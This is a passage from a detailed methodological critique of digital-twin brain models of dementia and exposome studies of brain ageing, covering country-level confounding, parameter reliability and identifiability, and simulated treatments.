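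The seven associations may also overlap. Countries with strong democracies often have higher incomes, cleaner water and better hospitals. If two indicators have a correlation of 0.8 across countries, putting both into one model makes the standard error of each about 1.7 times as large, because few countries are high on one and low on the other. One or two countries can then determine which indicator appears stronger. In the 2024 study *Brain clocks capture diversity and disparities in aging and dementia*, economic inequality predicted brain-age gaps better than air pollution did. That study used different countries and a different brain measure, so its ranking doesn't contradict the twin results, but it is a reason not to read much into the order of the team's strongest domains.

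### Adjusting for country

The main results of the twin study reportedly held after the team adjusted for country. This is a straightforward check for age or diagnosis, because every country has people of different ages and many have both patients and healthy people. But adjusting for country can remove the differences between countries that the researchers want to study with a national indicator.

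The usual method gives each country its own constant. For person *i* in country *c*, the model is

yᵢ = a_c + βx_c + eᵢ

where *y* is the brain feature, *x* is the national indicator, β is the association to be estimated and *e* is what remains. The constant a_c absorbs everything that the people of a country have in common, and the indicator is one of those things. Raising β by 1 and lowering each a_c by x_c leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot determine β.

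Researchers can get round this by assuming that the differences between countries are random draws from a bell-shaped distribution:

yᵢ = a + βx_c + u_c + eᵢ

Here u_c is the country's random departure from the overall pattern. This model can estimate β, with a standard error of about

SE = √[(τ² + σ²/m) / Σ(x_c − x̄)²]

where τ² is the variance between countries and σ² the variance between people in the same country. If τ² is 0.05, σ² is 0.95 and there are 437 people per country, scanning ten times as many people reduces the standard error by only 2%. Doubling the number of countries reduces it by about 29%. The method also assumes that u_c has no connection with the indicator. If countries with dirtier air also tend to have older scanners, that assumption fails and β includes the effect of the scanners.

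Another possibility is to use indicators that change from year to year. People scanned in the same country in 2012 and 2022 could then have different pollution figures, so an indicator could take more than 16 values and the model could include a constant for each country. But the comparison would depend on changes within a country over time, and a hospital may have replaced its scanner during those ten years.

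The press reports do not say which of these methods the team used. "Main results" might even refer mostly to age and diagnosis, with the exposome checked less strictly. A similar question is how the team adjusted for MRI scanner. Correcting for broad scanner type leaves most differences between countries in place, while fitting a separate constant for each machine removes them if no machine served two countries.

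If air pollution contributes to Alzheimer's disease, and the disease alters brain activity, then adjusting for diagnosis, which means comparing people with the same diagnosis, leaves out the effect pollution has through the disease. The remaining association could be smaller than pollution's total effect.

### Data about individuals

The analysis of healthcare access, childhood experiences and finances avoids several of these problems because these can differ between people scanned in the same hospital. The researchers don't have to assume that a national average applies to everyone, and they can give each country its own constant and still estimate the associations. If the associations remained after this adjustment, differences between countries could not explain them.

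The three topics match parts of the "multimodal social exposome" in *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging*, a score that combines education, food insecurity, financial status, access to healthcare and early experiences. The researchers compared this score with the results of speech clocks, which estimate a person's age from speech. People with worse social conditions tended to have speech that seemed older than they were. The correlation was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It was −0.28 in healthy people and −0.13 in patients with Alzheimer's disease, and the researchers found no such association within the groups with mild cognitive impairment or frontotemporal dementia. Associations of this size in the twins would be interesting but of little use for predicting any one person's result.

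Individual data also have weaknesses. An undiagnosed illness can harm a person's finances. Early frontotemporal degeneration, for example, may make someone spend recklessly or lose a job, and a later comparison would find unusual brain activity in patients with financial problems. Dementia can't have caused what happened in childhood, but it can affect what people remember about it, and a relative may have to answer the questions for some patients.

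Where specialist care is expensive or far away, poorer patients may see a neurologist, and so enter a study, only when their disease is advanced. Their brain activity would then differ from that of richer patients because they had been ill for longer. *Social exposome and brain health outcomes of dementia across Latin America*, which covers six countries, checks for this by accounting for disease severity, age at diagnosis and time since diagnosis. It also checks for effects of the scanner and head movement. The adjustments reported for the twins include diagnosis but not severity.

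The individual data partly resolve the objection to national indicators. If the team compared people within the same country, these data support an association between social conditions and the fitted parameters that doesn't depend on differences between countries. They can't show whether the same is true of democracy, soil, water or air, because they include no measures of these.

### 73 national indicators in 34 countries

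The largest comparison of this kind is the brain-clock study *The exposome of brain aging across 34 countries*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Its 18,701 participants were healthy or had one of the three diagnoses in the twin study. The researchers related the national indicators to brain-age gaps using generalised additive models, a form of regression that can fit curves as well as straight lines.

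The combined models explained up to 15.5 times as much variation in brain-age gaps as individual exposures did. At that ratio, a combined model would explain 15.5% of the variation if a single exposure explained 1%, but less than 2% if a single exposure explained 0.1%. A heavier burden of exposures was also associated with a 3.3 to 9.1 times higher risk of accelerated brain ageing, a larger increase than the one associated with a diagnosis. The two increases are hard to compare because a diagnosis is either present or absent, while the ratio for exposures depends on how far apart the high and low burdens are.

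Legaz and colleagues compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability of the data under the model. Lower values are better. The combined models beat the individual exposures by 2,034 to 3,127 points. Two hundred additional parameters would cost only 400 points, so extra flexibility alone does not account for the gap if the 18,701 people count as independent observations. But people from one country are not fully independent, and 73 indicators are more than enough to tell 34 countries apart. A model that can recognise each country can also reproduce differences that come from its hospitals or scanners.

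The findings held after the researchers adjusted for demographics, cognition, scanner type, data quality and a known bias in how brain clocks estimate age. The models also worked in people outside the original sample and in data that followed people over time. Testing a model on new people is most convincing when they come from countries absent from the model's training data, because otherwise a model that has only learned the differences between countries would also pass.

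Physical exposures were mainly associated with older-looking brain structure, especially in the limbic system, the cerebellum and regions below the cortex. Social exposures had stronger associations with brain function, in frontotemporal and limbic networks. The twins model brain function, so this result suggests that social and political conditions should matter most in them. The association with democratic conditions fits this, but the prominence of soil, water and air is more surprising, although the twins and the brain clocks summarise brain function in different ways.

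*Why dementia prevention falls short when we ignore the exposome*, a post about the project on a Springer Nature site for researchers, argues that the joint effect of exposures is greater than the sum of their separate effects. This is plausible, since dirty air may do more harm to people who can't see a doctor. But 73 indicators form 2,628 pairs, and 34 countries are too few to show which of those pairs interact. The post calls for local studies to identify the combinations that matter in each place.

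The post also recommends environmental regulation, social protection, access to healthcare and stable institutions. There are good reasons for all of these apart from brain ageing, but recommending them on the basis of brain ageing depends on a causal claim. The paper's abstract makes this claim, ending with the statement that the exposome accelerates brain ageing. BarcelonaBeta Brain Research Centre's *how environment influences biological brain ageing* likewise describes living conditions as speeding up or slowing down the brain's biological age. The study's design supports the more limited conclusion that brains tend to look older in countries where many conditions are worse, and that a combination of indicators tracks this better than any single one.

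### Half a million adults in one country

In *Exposome‐wide association study and predictive risk score for incident Alzheimer's disease*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead used individual data and followed people in the United Kingdom to see who developed dementia. The 499,992 participants came from the UK Biobank, a large health database. They were aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, and none had a dementia diagnosis. Over a median of 15.3 years, 8,881 (1.77%) developed dementia, including 4,000 with Alzheimer's disease.

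The Harvard-led team tested 193 exposures, including diet, sleep, income, noise, green space and air pollution. For each one it fitted a Cox model, which describes the rate at which people develop a disease:

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(βx + …)

Here h₀(t) is the rate at time *t* for a reference person, *x* is the exposure, and the dots stand for adjustments for age, sex, ethnicity, general health, the centre that examined the person, and variants of APOE, the gene with the best-known effect on Alzheimer's risk. The hazard ratio, exp(β), compares the rates in people whose exposure differs by one unit, so a ratio of 1.2 means a 20% higher rate per unit of exposure.

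Testing 193 exposures at the 5% threshold would produce about ten associations by chance alone. The researchers found 118 at that level. They then divided the threshold by 193, and 76 associations remained. Of these, 45 went with a higher risk of dementia and 31 with a lower risk. For Alzheimer's disease alone, 34 remained. Some of the results for dementia were:

| Exposure | Compared with | Hazard ratio |
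|---|---|---|
| Never eating eggs | Eating eggs | 1.76 |
| Being unemployed | Being employed | 1.72 |
| Renting a home | Owning one | 1.64 |
| Taking 2.67 more medicines | | 1.19 |
| Breathing 9.7 µg/m³ more nitrogen dioxide | | 1.08 |
| Using a computer 1.37 more hours a day | | 0.86 |
| Living with a partner | Other arrangements | 0.78 |

Adjusting for the examination centre works well here because people who attended the same centre lived on different streets and had different incomes and habits. The association with nitrogen dioxide, a gas produced by traffic and other fuel burning, gives some independent support to the air pollution finding in the twins. The association is small. If the average risk over the follow-up is 1.77%, a hazard ratio of 1.08 adds one to two cases per thousand people. The study did not examine brain activity, and it cannot test the finding on democracy because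 all the participants lived in the same country.

The result for eggs is a reason for caution. No known property of eggs would explain a difference that large, and Live Well News' *Exposome study ties 76 everyday exposures to dementia risk* (2026) suggests that undiagnosed illness may account for it. Alzheimer's disease develops for many years before diagnosis and may change what people eat, how they sleep and whether they exercise during that time. The same association appeared in most subgroups of age, sex and genetic risk, but that doesn't rule out early illness, which could change habits in every subgroup.

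If poor sleep slowly damages the brain, people who sleep badly should still have a higher risk of dementia ten years later. If early dementia disturbs sleep instead, the association should be strongest among people diagnosed soon after they answered the questions. Li and colleagues found that the associations for seven exposures changed over time. Those for sleep and mood were strongest early on, and the apparent benefit of physical activity also faded. This would be expected if early illness explained part of the associations, although a real effect could also fade as people changed their habits. Leaving out everyone diagnosed in the first five or ten years would be a useful further test.

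The number of medicines people took was the strongest predictor in the team's machine-learning model. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Environmental Exposures Associated With Alzheimer’s Disease and Related Dementias* explains that this probably reflects people's existing health problems rather than an effect of the drugs. An exposure like this can still help predict dementia. When the researchers combined exposures into a risk score, people in the highest quarter developed dementia at about three times the rate of those in the lowest.

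Overall, the exposures improved dementia prediction only modestly. Given one person who later developed dementia and one who did not, a model with age, sex, ethnicity, general health and APOE gave the first person the higher risk 67.8% of the time. Adding the exposures raised this to 71.8%. UK Biobank participants are healthier and better off than the general population, most are White British, and the team used exposures from only one point in time.

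Two of the researchers, Chenshuang Li and Chirag Patel, told Nadendla (2026, *Harvard Study Predicts Environmental Risks for Alzheimer’s*) that their results prove correlation, not causation. They are working with colleagues on an experiment that could establish whether certain exposures cause dementia.

### What it would take to identify a cause

In *Linking the exposome to the brain-behaviour phenotype*, Genon, Ibáñez and colleagues (2026) explain that this is so hard because exposures and the brain can affect each other, and because the timing, duration and order of exposures affect the associations researchers find. Their account is considerably more careful than the abstract of the 34-country study, which Ibáñez also co-wrote.

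Reverse causation is hardly a concern with national indicators, because one person's brain disease does not affect a country's air quality or elections. The main problem with these indicators is that countries also differ in many other ways. With individual data, researchers can compare people within one country, but illness may have changed a person's exposure. An association found in both kinds of data would therefore be more convincing than one found in only one kind. The reports on the twins do not describe such a match, because the national and individual analyses covered different living conditions.

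Following the same people over time would help establish the order of events. If pollution alters brain activity, people who move to a more polluted city should show a change after the move, and a larger one than people who stay. But people choose where to move, sometimes because of their health or income. Researchers therefore look for changes participants did not choose, such as the closure of a power station, and compare the affected people with similar people elsewhere.

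Researchers can sometimes run an experiment. Genon and colleagues cite a trial that tested how greening vacant land affects residents' mental health. Its researchers randomly chose which areas to treat, so the residents of treated and untreated areas should have been alike on average beforehand. Researchers could scan people before and after a similar programme and fit a twin to each scan. They cannot randomly assign political systems to countries, so the evidence on democracy will have to come from less direct comparisons.

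Genon and colleagues also see promise in generative models, which simulate how data arise, and in machine learning designed to estimate causes. The twins are generative models of brain activity, but they contain no equation for how air pollution changes inhibition. Simulating cleaner air would require a separate estimate of that effect, and a correlation across 16 countries is a weak basis for one.

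## How far a fitted model measures one person's brain

Comparing the twins by age, diagnosis and living conditions makes sense only if their parameters measure something about each person's brain. A close match between a simulated scan and the real one is not enough to show this, because the model might match another person's scan nearly as well, or match the right scan with parameters that misrepresent the biology.

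### A good match may not be personal

Functional connectivity is broadly similar from one person to the next. In nearly everyone, for example, activity in the visual regions of the two hemispheres rises and falls together. Suppose this shared pattern accounts for half the variation among a person's 4,005 correlations, and the other half is particular to that person. A model that perfectly reproduced only the shared pattern would have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with every scan in the study. That is a high score for this kind of model, even though everyone would have the same twin.

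Part of any match also comes from the connectome, because strongly connected regions tend to have similar signals. Zhang, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *In vivo whole-cortex marker of excitation-inhibition ratio indexes cortical maturation*, fitted a version of the DMF to the combined scans of 335 young adults. In a separate group of 334, simulated and real functional connectivity correlated at 0.71. The connectome alone, without simulation, correlated with real functional connectivity at 0.48.

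*Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease* reports an average correlation of 0.45 across 30 individual patients. Every patient's model matched the real scan better than the patient's connectome did, so the simulation captured something that the wiring alone did not. The close match reported for the twins would be easier to judge with a similar comparison against the connectome.

To find out how personal a model is, researchers can compare it with other people's scans:

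I_diff = I_self − I_others

I_self is the average correlation between each person's model and their own scan, and I_others is the average correlation between models and other people's scans. If I_diff is zero, swapping the models among participants would make no difference.

### Cooperation and competition between regions

*Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* (Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 100 people. Its model is simpler than the twins' HDMF and represents each region as an oscillator, which tends to rise and fall at its own rate. A person's diffusion scan determines which regions are connected, and fitting then adjusts each connection's strength separately.

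In most whole-brain models, all connections between regions are cooperative, meaning that more activity in one region raises activity in the other. Luppi and colleagues also fitted a version that allowed competitive connections, in which more activity in one region lowers activity in the other. Fitting could have left every connection cooperative, but it made about a quarter of them competitive.

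| Model | Correlation with own scan | Correlation with other people's scans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation only | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Cooperation and competition | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The middle column follows from the other two. With cooperation only, a model matched another person's scan about two-thirds as well as the scan of the person it was fitted to. Allowing competition improved both matches, but the match with the model's own person improved more.

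Extra flexibility doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The cooperative model still did worse even when the researchers gave it more than twice as many adjustable connections. When they made every competitive connection cooperative but kept its strength, the match got much worse.

The models also had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the same scans used in this comparison, so some of the difference between self and others could come from chance fluctuations on the day. When Luppi and colleagues fitted the models to the first half of each scan and compared them with the second half, the models could still distinguish between people. However, both halves came from one session, when the person was in the same position and probably similarly alert, so a scan from another day would be a harder test.

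This comparison exchanged the scans but not the connectomes. To learn how much a person's own connectome contributes, researchers would also have to fit a model to that person's scan using someone else's connectome. This matters for the digital twins because many or all of them may share a single connectome.

All long-range connections in the DMF are excitatory, so the HDMF probably lacks this kind of competition too. The twins would not necessarily have a difference of 0.16, since the equations and fitting methods differ. Even the cooperative oscillator model adjusted every connection, while the twins may have had only a few adjustable parameters.

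### The number of adjustable parameters

Barkhau, Pellengahr and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Personalized Neuroscience*, tested how much this number matters in a model closely related to the twins'. They fitted a version of the DMF to 1,444 scans from 953 healthy people, 491 of whom returned for a second scan. All three versions in the table started from each person's own connectome.

| What the fitting could adjust | Parameters | Variation in functional connectivity explained |
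|---|---|---|
| Four settings for the whole brain | 4 | 4% |
| Global coupling and three settings for each region | 658 | 19% |
| Four settings for the whole brain and the strength of every connection | 23,875 | 56% |

The researchers then tried to identify people from their simulated functional connectivity. They succeeded less than 1% of the time with four parameters and almost every time with 23,875.

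The success of the largest version is less impressive because the model had slightly more adjustable parameters than the 23,871 correlations it had to match, one for each pair of its 219 regions. Barkhau and colleagues limited how freely the model could fit these correlations by penalising it for moving far from the person's connectome. Even so, a model with so many parameters can come close to storing a copy of the scan, which would identify the person without explaining the correlations.

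The twins may be more like the smallest version, because an average of about 430 simulations per person is few for a search over many parameters. If the team had compared every scan with one shared grid of 20 values for each of two parameters, there would be only 400 possible twins, each shared by an average of 17 people. The team could have avoided this with a finer search or personal connectomes. But fitting a model separately to each of 6,986 people does not necessarily produce 6,986 different models.

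Researchers may learn little about a person from a model that can identify them. Barkhau and colleagues found only small associations between the fitted parameters and age, gender or intelligence scores, and they found little more with machine learning. They argue that a trait such as intelligence may not correspond to individual parameters. But their participants were all healthy, and associations could be stronger in the twin study, which includes people with dementia and people aged up to 100.

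### Scanning the same person twice

A parameter that measures a lasting feature of someone's brain should have a similar value when that person returns for another scan. The developers of cuBNM tested this in 217 unrelated young adults who had scans on two days. They fitted a separate model to each session and calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient, which in simplified form is

ICC = B / (B + W)

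where *B* is the variance between people and *W* is the variance between scans of the same person. An ICC of 1 means that repeat scans always agree. At 0, two scans of one person are no more alike than scans of two different people.

The developers also measured heritability, the share of the variation between people that genetic differences account for. For this they used 188 pairs of siblings who were twins in the ordinary sense. A simple estimate is

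h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each *r* is the correlation between the two members of a pair. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half on average, so a large difference between the two correlations suggests a genetic influence. If identical twins had a correlation of 0.35 and fraternal twins 0.21, for instance, heritability would be 0.28.

| Measure | ICC | Heritability |
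|---|---|---|
| Functional connectivity in the real scan | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Functional connectivity in the simulation | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Connectome | | 0.40 |

These figures are averages over pairs of regions. Quantities inside the simulation, such as average synaptic activity, were about as reliable as simulated connectivity. The models were therefore somewhat less reliable than the scans they came from, and less heritable.

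An ICC of 0.45 is good enough for comparing large groups, because chance differences between scans largely cancel out with 500 people in a group. These differences still weaken correlations. If the true correlation between a parameter and a perfectly measured trait is 0.3, researchers will observe about 0.3 × √0.45, or 0.20.

For one person, the uncertainty is much greater. If someone's inhibition parameter measures two standard deviations above average and the ICC is 0.45, the best estimate of that person's usual value is 0.9 standard deviations above average. The 95% range runs from about −0.1 to 1.9, so the usual value could be close to average or nearly as high as the measured one.

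The twins' parameters could be less reliable still. cuBNM's developers used scans of nearly 15 minutes, while those in many clinical studies last only five to ten. They also used the same personal connectome for both of a person's sessions, which makes the two models more alike whatever the fMRI scans contain. If the twins share a connectome, their reliability doesn't get this increase. The press reports on the twins give no results from repeat scans.

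The heritability figures are evidence that the models capture something real, since people do not inherit random noise, but they don't show what it is. Each model starts from a connectome, which is itself heritable. Head shape, blood vessel responses and the tendency to move in a scanner can also run in families.

### When several sets of parameters fit

Even a perfectly repeatable scan might not determine the parameters. Researchers call a parameter identifiable if the data single out its value, and two simulated regions are enough to show how this can fail. Each region excites the other with strength *c*. Each also returns towards rest at a rate *a*, which increases with local inhibition, while random noise keeps disturbing both:

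dx₁/dt = −ax₁ + cx₂ + noise

dx₂/dt = −ax₂ + cx₁ + noise

If the noise is equally strong and independent in the two regions, the correlation between their signals is

r = c/a

Suppose that the correlation is 0.3 in a typical healthy person and 0.6 in a patient. Stronger coupling could explain the difference, and so could weaker inhibition:

| Model | Coupling *c* (per second) | Return rate *a* (per second) | Correlation | Time for a shared disturbance to fade by about two-thirds (s) |
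|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Patient, stronger coupling | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Patient, weaker inhibition | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

Both models of the patient fit perfectly, and so does every other pair of values in which *c* is 60% of *a*. Adding the other 88 regions wouldn't help choose between them if *c* and *a* remained the only adjustable numbers, because all 4,005 correlations would still depend only on the ratio of *c* to *a*.

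Of the two models of the patient, the one with weaker inhibition has disturbances that last twice as long and fluctuations with twice the variance. An fMRI scan is of limited help in detecting either difference, because the BOLD signal has no absolute scale that would reveal the size of the neural fluctuations, and the slow response of blood vessels blurs timing differences of a few seconds. Luppi and colleagues also matched the correlation between one region's signal and another's a moment later, which preserves some of the timing, though EEG and MEG preserve much more.

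The DMF has a similar ambiguity. In its equation for excitatory neurons, the global coupling G and the local weight w₊ both multiply the synaptic strength Jᴺ. If researchers double G and w₊ and halve Jᴺ, these neurons receive the same excitation as before. Inhibitory neurons receive less, so they fire more slowly. Raising Jᵢ compensates and returns the excitatory rate to 3 Hz. The average currents into the excitatory neurons are then the same, but with commonly used constants the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory synaptic activity is about a fifth higher. A researcher who used that ratio to measure the excitation-inhibition balance would find a difference between two models with very similar activity.

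This has happened in practice. When cuBNM's developers mapped the quality of fit across these three parameters, the good solutions formed a curved sheet at low values of G and a second, smaller area where G and w₊ were high and Jᴺ was lower.

Self-adjusting inhibition can make global coupling (G) harder to identify. When Abeysuriya and colleagues used balanced inhibition, their model's match to the data depended much less on G. If many values of G match about equally well, the recording contains little information about which one is right.

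Adding parameters to a model often makes their fitted values less repeatable. Wischnewski, Jarre and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring dynamical whole-brain models in high-dimensional parameter spaces*, fitted an oscillator model to scans of 272 people, first with two or three parameters and then with about 100. They repeated each search from different starting points. With about 100 parameters, the model matched the scans much better, and nearly equally well in every search, but the parameter values varied more between searches. The values still contained useful information, since a classifier using the coupling parameters told men from women better than one using the simpler model's results.

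A group difference can also persist when the parameters that explain it change. *Restoring Synaptic Balance in Schizophrenia* describes a model of the circuit between the thalamus and the cortex in which many parameters, especially those for NMDA receptors, could not be reliably identified. When the researchers fixed the least identifiable parameters and repeated the analysis, they again found an imbalance between excitation and inhibition, but different parameters accounted for it. A finding that dementia alters this balance in the twins may likewise be more reliable than a claim about which synapses are responsible.

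Better data can solve only part of this problem. *Virtual brain twins* distinguishes ambiguity caused by too little data or too simple a model from degeneracy, the ability of different structures to produce the same function. Degeneracy is a natural property of the brain and helps it withstand damage. Two people's brains may really produce similar activity with different combinations of connections and inhibition. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure something other than that activity, or run an experiment in which the two brains respond differently.

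Researchers can test directly how serious the ambiguity is by simulating a scan with known parameters, fitting the model to it as though it came from a person, and checking whether they recover the original values. Luppi and colleagues did this, and for most individuals the recovered connection strengths correlated with the originals at about 0.85 or more. That is reassuring for their model, although the test assumes that the equations are right. The twin team could run the same test with its three million simulations, because it already knows the parameters used in each one.

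### The comparison with grey matter

The team checked the models against biology and found that regional excitability in the models correlated with the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's neuronal cell bodies and synapses. This volume is measured from an anatomical MRI scan, which shows how much tissue there is rather than how active it is. If the team did not use these volumes to fit the models, the correlation links the models to a measurement they were not designed to match.

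Moguilner and colleagues used tissue loss to set the inhibition in their earlier model of dementia, so any correlation between the two would have been a consequence of the design. Even in a model that does not do this, volume is only an indirect measure of excitability, because a region can lose tissue while its remaining neurons become more excitable, become less excitable or stay the same.

Tissue loss could also affect the fitted parameters. When a region shrinks, fluid may fill part of the space and weaken the region's fMRI signal. Suppose the true correlation between two regions is 0.6, and noise adds half as much variance as the neural signal in each. The measured correlation is then 0.40. If shrinkage reduces the amplitude of the neural signal measured in one region by 30%, the measured correlation falls to about 0.34, even though the neurons behave as before. The fitting might then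 change excitability to match the weaker correlation.

The connectome could also produce a correlation across regions. Larger regions often have more traced fibres, which makes their connections look stronger. The HDMF responds to stronger input by increasing inhibition, so its regional settings partly follow the connectome. If the twins share a connectome, much of that pattern would be the same in all of them, whatever each person's scans looked like.

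A correlation across people would be more informative about individuals. It would mean that among people of the same age and diagnosis, those with more grey matter in a region tended to have a different level of excitability there. The team could test how specific the relationship is to each person by pairing each digital twin with another person's grey matter data. If the correlation stayed about the same, it would reflect a pattern common to all brains.

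### A test with a sedative

A drug experiment is a stronger check, because researchers change the biology themselves and know roughly what the model should show. Zhang and colleagues used fMRI scans from a study of alprazolam, a tranquilliser that strengthens the effect of GABA at its receptors. Forty-five people each had one session with the drug and one with a placebo, and neither they nor the staff running the sessions knew which was which.

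Zhang and colleagues defined the excitation-inhibition ratio as

E/I = average Sᴱ / average Sᴵ

using the model's excitatory and inhibitory synaptic activity. They predicted that alprazolam would lower it. To guard against overfitting, they divided the participants into three groups of 15. For each condition, they used the first group to generate 250 candidate sets of parameters, the second to choose the best ten, and the third to check that these also worked in new people.

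The estimated ratio was lower with alprazolam in all 68 regions, and statistically significantly so in 67. It fell further in regions with more of the receptors the drug acts on, with a correlation of 0.52. The receptor map came from radioactive tracer scans of a different group of people. The results were similar when the researchers divided the participants in five ways, and participants moved a similar amount in both sessions.

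The model therefore detected a change in the right direction and, to some extent, in the right places. This is much better evidence that the estimate is related to inhibition than a correlation with tissue volume is. But it is weaker evidence than 67 separate successes, because the model had only ten adjustable parameters and its local settings had to follow a mixture of two existing brain maps. Changing a few of those parameters could lower the ratio everywhere at once.

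The scans covered less than half of each of 26 regions, so the researchers estimated the parameters from the other 42 of the 68 regions and extended the results to the whole cortex. The participants had been doing a task during the scans, so the researchers also had to remove its estimated effect from the signal. Alprazolam makes people drowsy, and drowsiness changes functional connectivity. Comparing it with a sedative that acts on a different receptor would show whether the model responds specifically to GABA or to drowsiness in general.

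Most importantly for the twins, Zhang and colleagues fitted their models to groups. They also did this in their study of development, sorting 885 people aged 8 to 23 by age into 29 groups of about 30. The ratio fell with age, with a correlation of −0.51 across the groups. Grouping 30 people removes much of the variation between individuals. If it removed as much as ordinary averaging does, the correlation across individuals would be only about −0.11.

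A comparable test of the twins would fit one model to each person's drug scan and another to their placebo scan, without telling the analysts which was which. Guessing would identify the drug session half the time, so if the analysts could usually identify it from the inhibition parameters, the twins would be measuring a change in an individual brain.

### What counts as a twin

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine define a digital twin as a model that imitates the structure and behaviour of a real system, keeps receiving data from that system, makes predictions and informs decisions. In a typical example, sensors on an aircraft engine send temperature and vibration readings to a computer model, engineers use the model to plan maintenance, and data from the repaired engine then update the model.

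By this definition, the 6,986 models are not yet digital twins. Each represents a person's brain activity at the time of the scan, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model changes as the person ages or falls ill. The models also do not meet the stricter definition that IFLScience uses.

Neuroscientists often use the word "twin" more loosely. In *Virtual brain twins* and similar work, a personalised model counts as a twin even without regular updates. Other researchers, such as Barkhau and colleagues, avoid the issue by writing about personalised or individualised models. The looser usage usefully distinguishes a model fitted to one person from one fitted to a group average, but readers who know the term from engineering may assume that someone has been checking the model against the person and correcting it.

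Regular updates would also require more reliable measurements. With an ICC of 0.45, a parameter would have to change by about two standard deviations between two scans before researchers could be reasonably sure that the difference was more than noise. Averaging scans would help, but raising the ICC to 0.8 would take about five per visit.

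## Simulated treatments and the tests they need

Researchers could explore treatments for someone with dementia by changing a setting in the fitted model to imitate a treatment, then running the model again to see whether its activity looks healthier. The team proposes to use the twins in this way to simulate drugs and improvements in living conditions, but the published accounts contain no results from either.

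### A virtual experiment step by step

Suppose a 72-year-old patient has Alzheimer's disease, and researchers want to know what stronger inhibition would do. They could proceed as follows:

1. Run the patient's fitted model many times and average features such as firing rate and regularity.
2. Use the twins of healthy people to estimate the average and spread of each feature at age 72.
3. Express each of the patient's features as *z*, its distance from the healthy average in standard deviations, and combine them into one distance D, with the same formula as for the patient groups.
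4. Raise inhibition in every region by a chosen amount and leave the other settings alone.
5. Run the model again with the same random noise as before, so that chance cannot explain a difference, and recalculate D.

The results might look like these invented ones:

| Increase in inhibition | Firing rate (*z*) | Regularity (*z*) | Excitation-inhibition ratio (*z*) | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
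| None | 1.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 0.4 | −1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 20% | −1.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 2.2 |

An increase of 10% brings this model closest to the healthy average, and 20% overshoots.

For almost any parameter, either a small increase or a small decrease will move the model closer to the healthy average, so researchers who try several parameters will nearly always find a "treatment". They could use the same procedure to move the model towards the average for a different disease. More typical activity would also not necessarily help the patient think better, because some of the unusual activity may be compensating for damage.

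Two models that fit a scan equally well can also respond differently to the same simulated treatment. In the earlier example of two connected regions, either stronger coupling or weaker inhibition could explain a patient's correlation of 0.6. Suppose a drug makes both regions return to rest faster, raising the rate by 0.5 per second. The correlation then falls to 0.4 in the model with stronger coupling and to 0.3, the healthy value, in the model with weaker inhibition. Researchers should therefore repeat a virtual experiment with every set of parameters that fits well and report the range of results. A real scan taken after the drug could then help them choose between the models.

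### From a dose to a parameter

The team proposes adding maps of glutamate and GABA receptors to the model to simulate drugs. Researchers make these maps by injecting a radioactive tracer that attaches to one type of receptor and measuring where it collects. The maps show where a drug can act, but researchers also need to know how much to change the model for a given dose.

A simple version for a drug that strengthens inhibition has two steps:

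θ = C / (C + K)

Jᵢ′ = Jᵢ(1 + kθRᵢ)

Here C is the drug's concentration in the brain, K is the concentration that occupies half the receptors, and θ is the share of receptors occupied. Rᵢ is the receptor density in region *i* relative to the brain average. The constant *k* is the increase in inhibition that the drug would cause in a region with average receptor density if it occupied every receptor.

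If C equals K and *k* is 0.4, inhibition rises by 20% in an average region and by 10% in a region with half as many receptors. Doubling the concentration raises inhibition in the average region by only 27%, rather than 40%, because fewer receptors remain free. If *k* is 0.1, the original concentration raises inhibition in the average region by 5%. Rᵢ comes from the map, and pharmacologists have measured K for many drugs. *k* depends on the model, so researchers have to estimate it from recordings of people who have taken the drug.

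The alprazolam experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a start, but it compared a drug session with a placebo session in groups, so it cannot show how the effect grows with the dose. For glutamate, *Fine-tuning neural excitation/inhibition for tailored ketamine use in treatment-resistant depression* (Fagerholm, Leech and colleagues, 2021) estimated the strength of interactions between excitatory and inhibitory neurons from magnetic recordings of 18 patients and 18 healthy people. They were recorded at baseline and again six to nine hours after ketamine and after placebo. The body clears half a dose of ketamine in roughly three hours, so these recordings mostly capture the brain's later reaction rather than the immediate effect of blocking its receptors. A simulation would need different settings for each effect.

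Ketamine also shows why a receptor map may not be detailed enough. It blocks NMDA receptors, which are excitatory but found on both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. If it mainly affects inhibitory neurons, excitation in the circuit can rise. Lowering Jᴺ throughout a DMF model weakens the input to both populations, so it could change activity in the wrong direction.

*Multiscale dynamic mean field (MDMF) model relates resting-state brain dynamics* describes another approach, a DMF that takes glutamate and GABA concentrations as inputs, and tests values from 0.1 to 15 millimoles per litre. Magnetic resonance spectroscopy can measure these concentrations in people, but only as an average over a fairly large piece of tissue, and the measurement includes glutamate that cells use for purposes other than signalling. This approach is better suited to a treatment that changes the amount of GABA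 than to alprazolam, which changes how receptors respond to GABA.

The twins' receptor maps would probably come from other, healthy people. A patient who has lost neurons in a region has also lost the receptors on them, so a map from healthy people could exaggerate the drug's effect in the regions the disease has damaged most.

### When the model cancels the treatment

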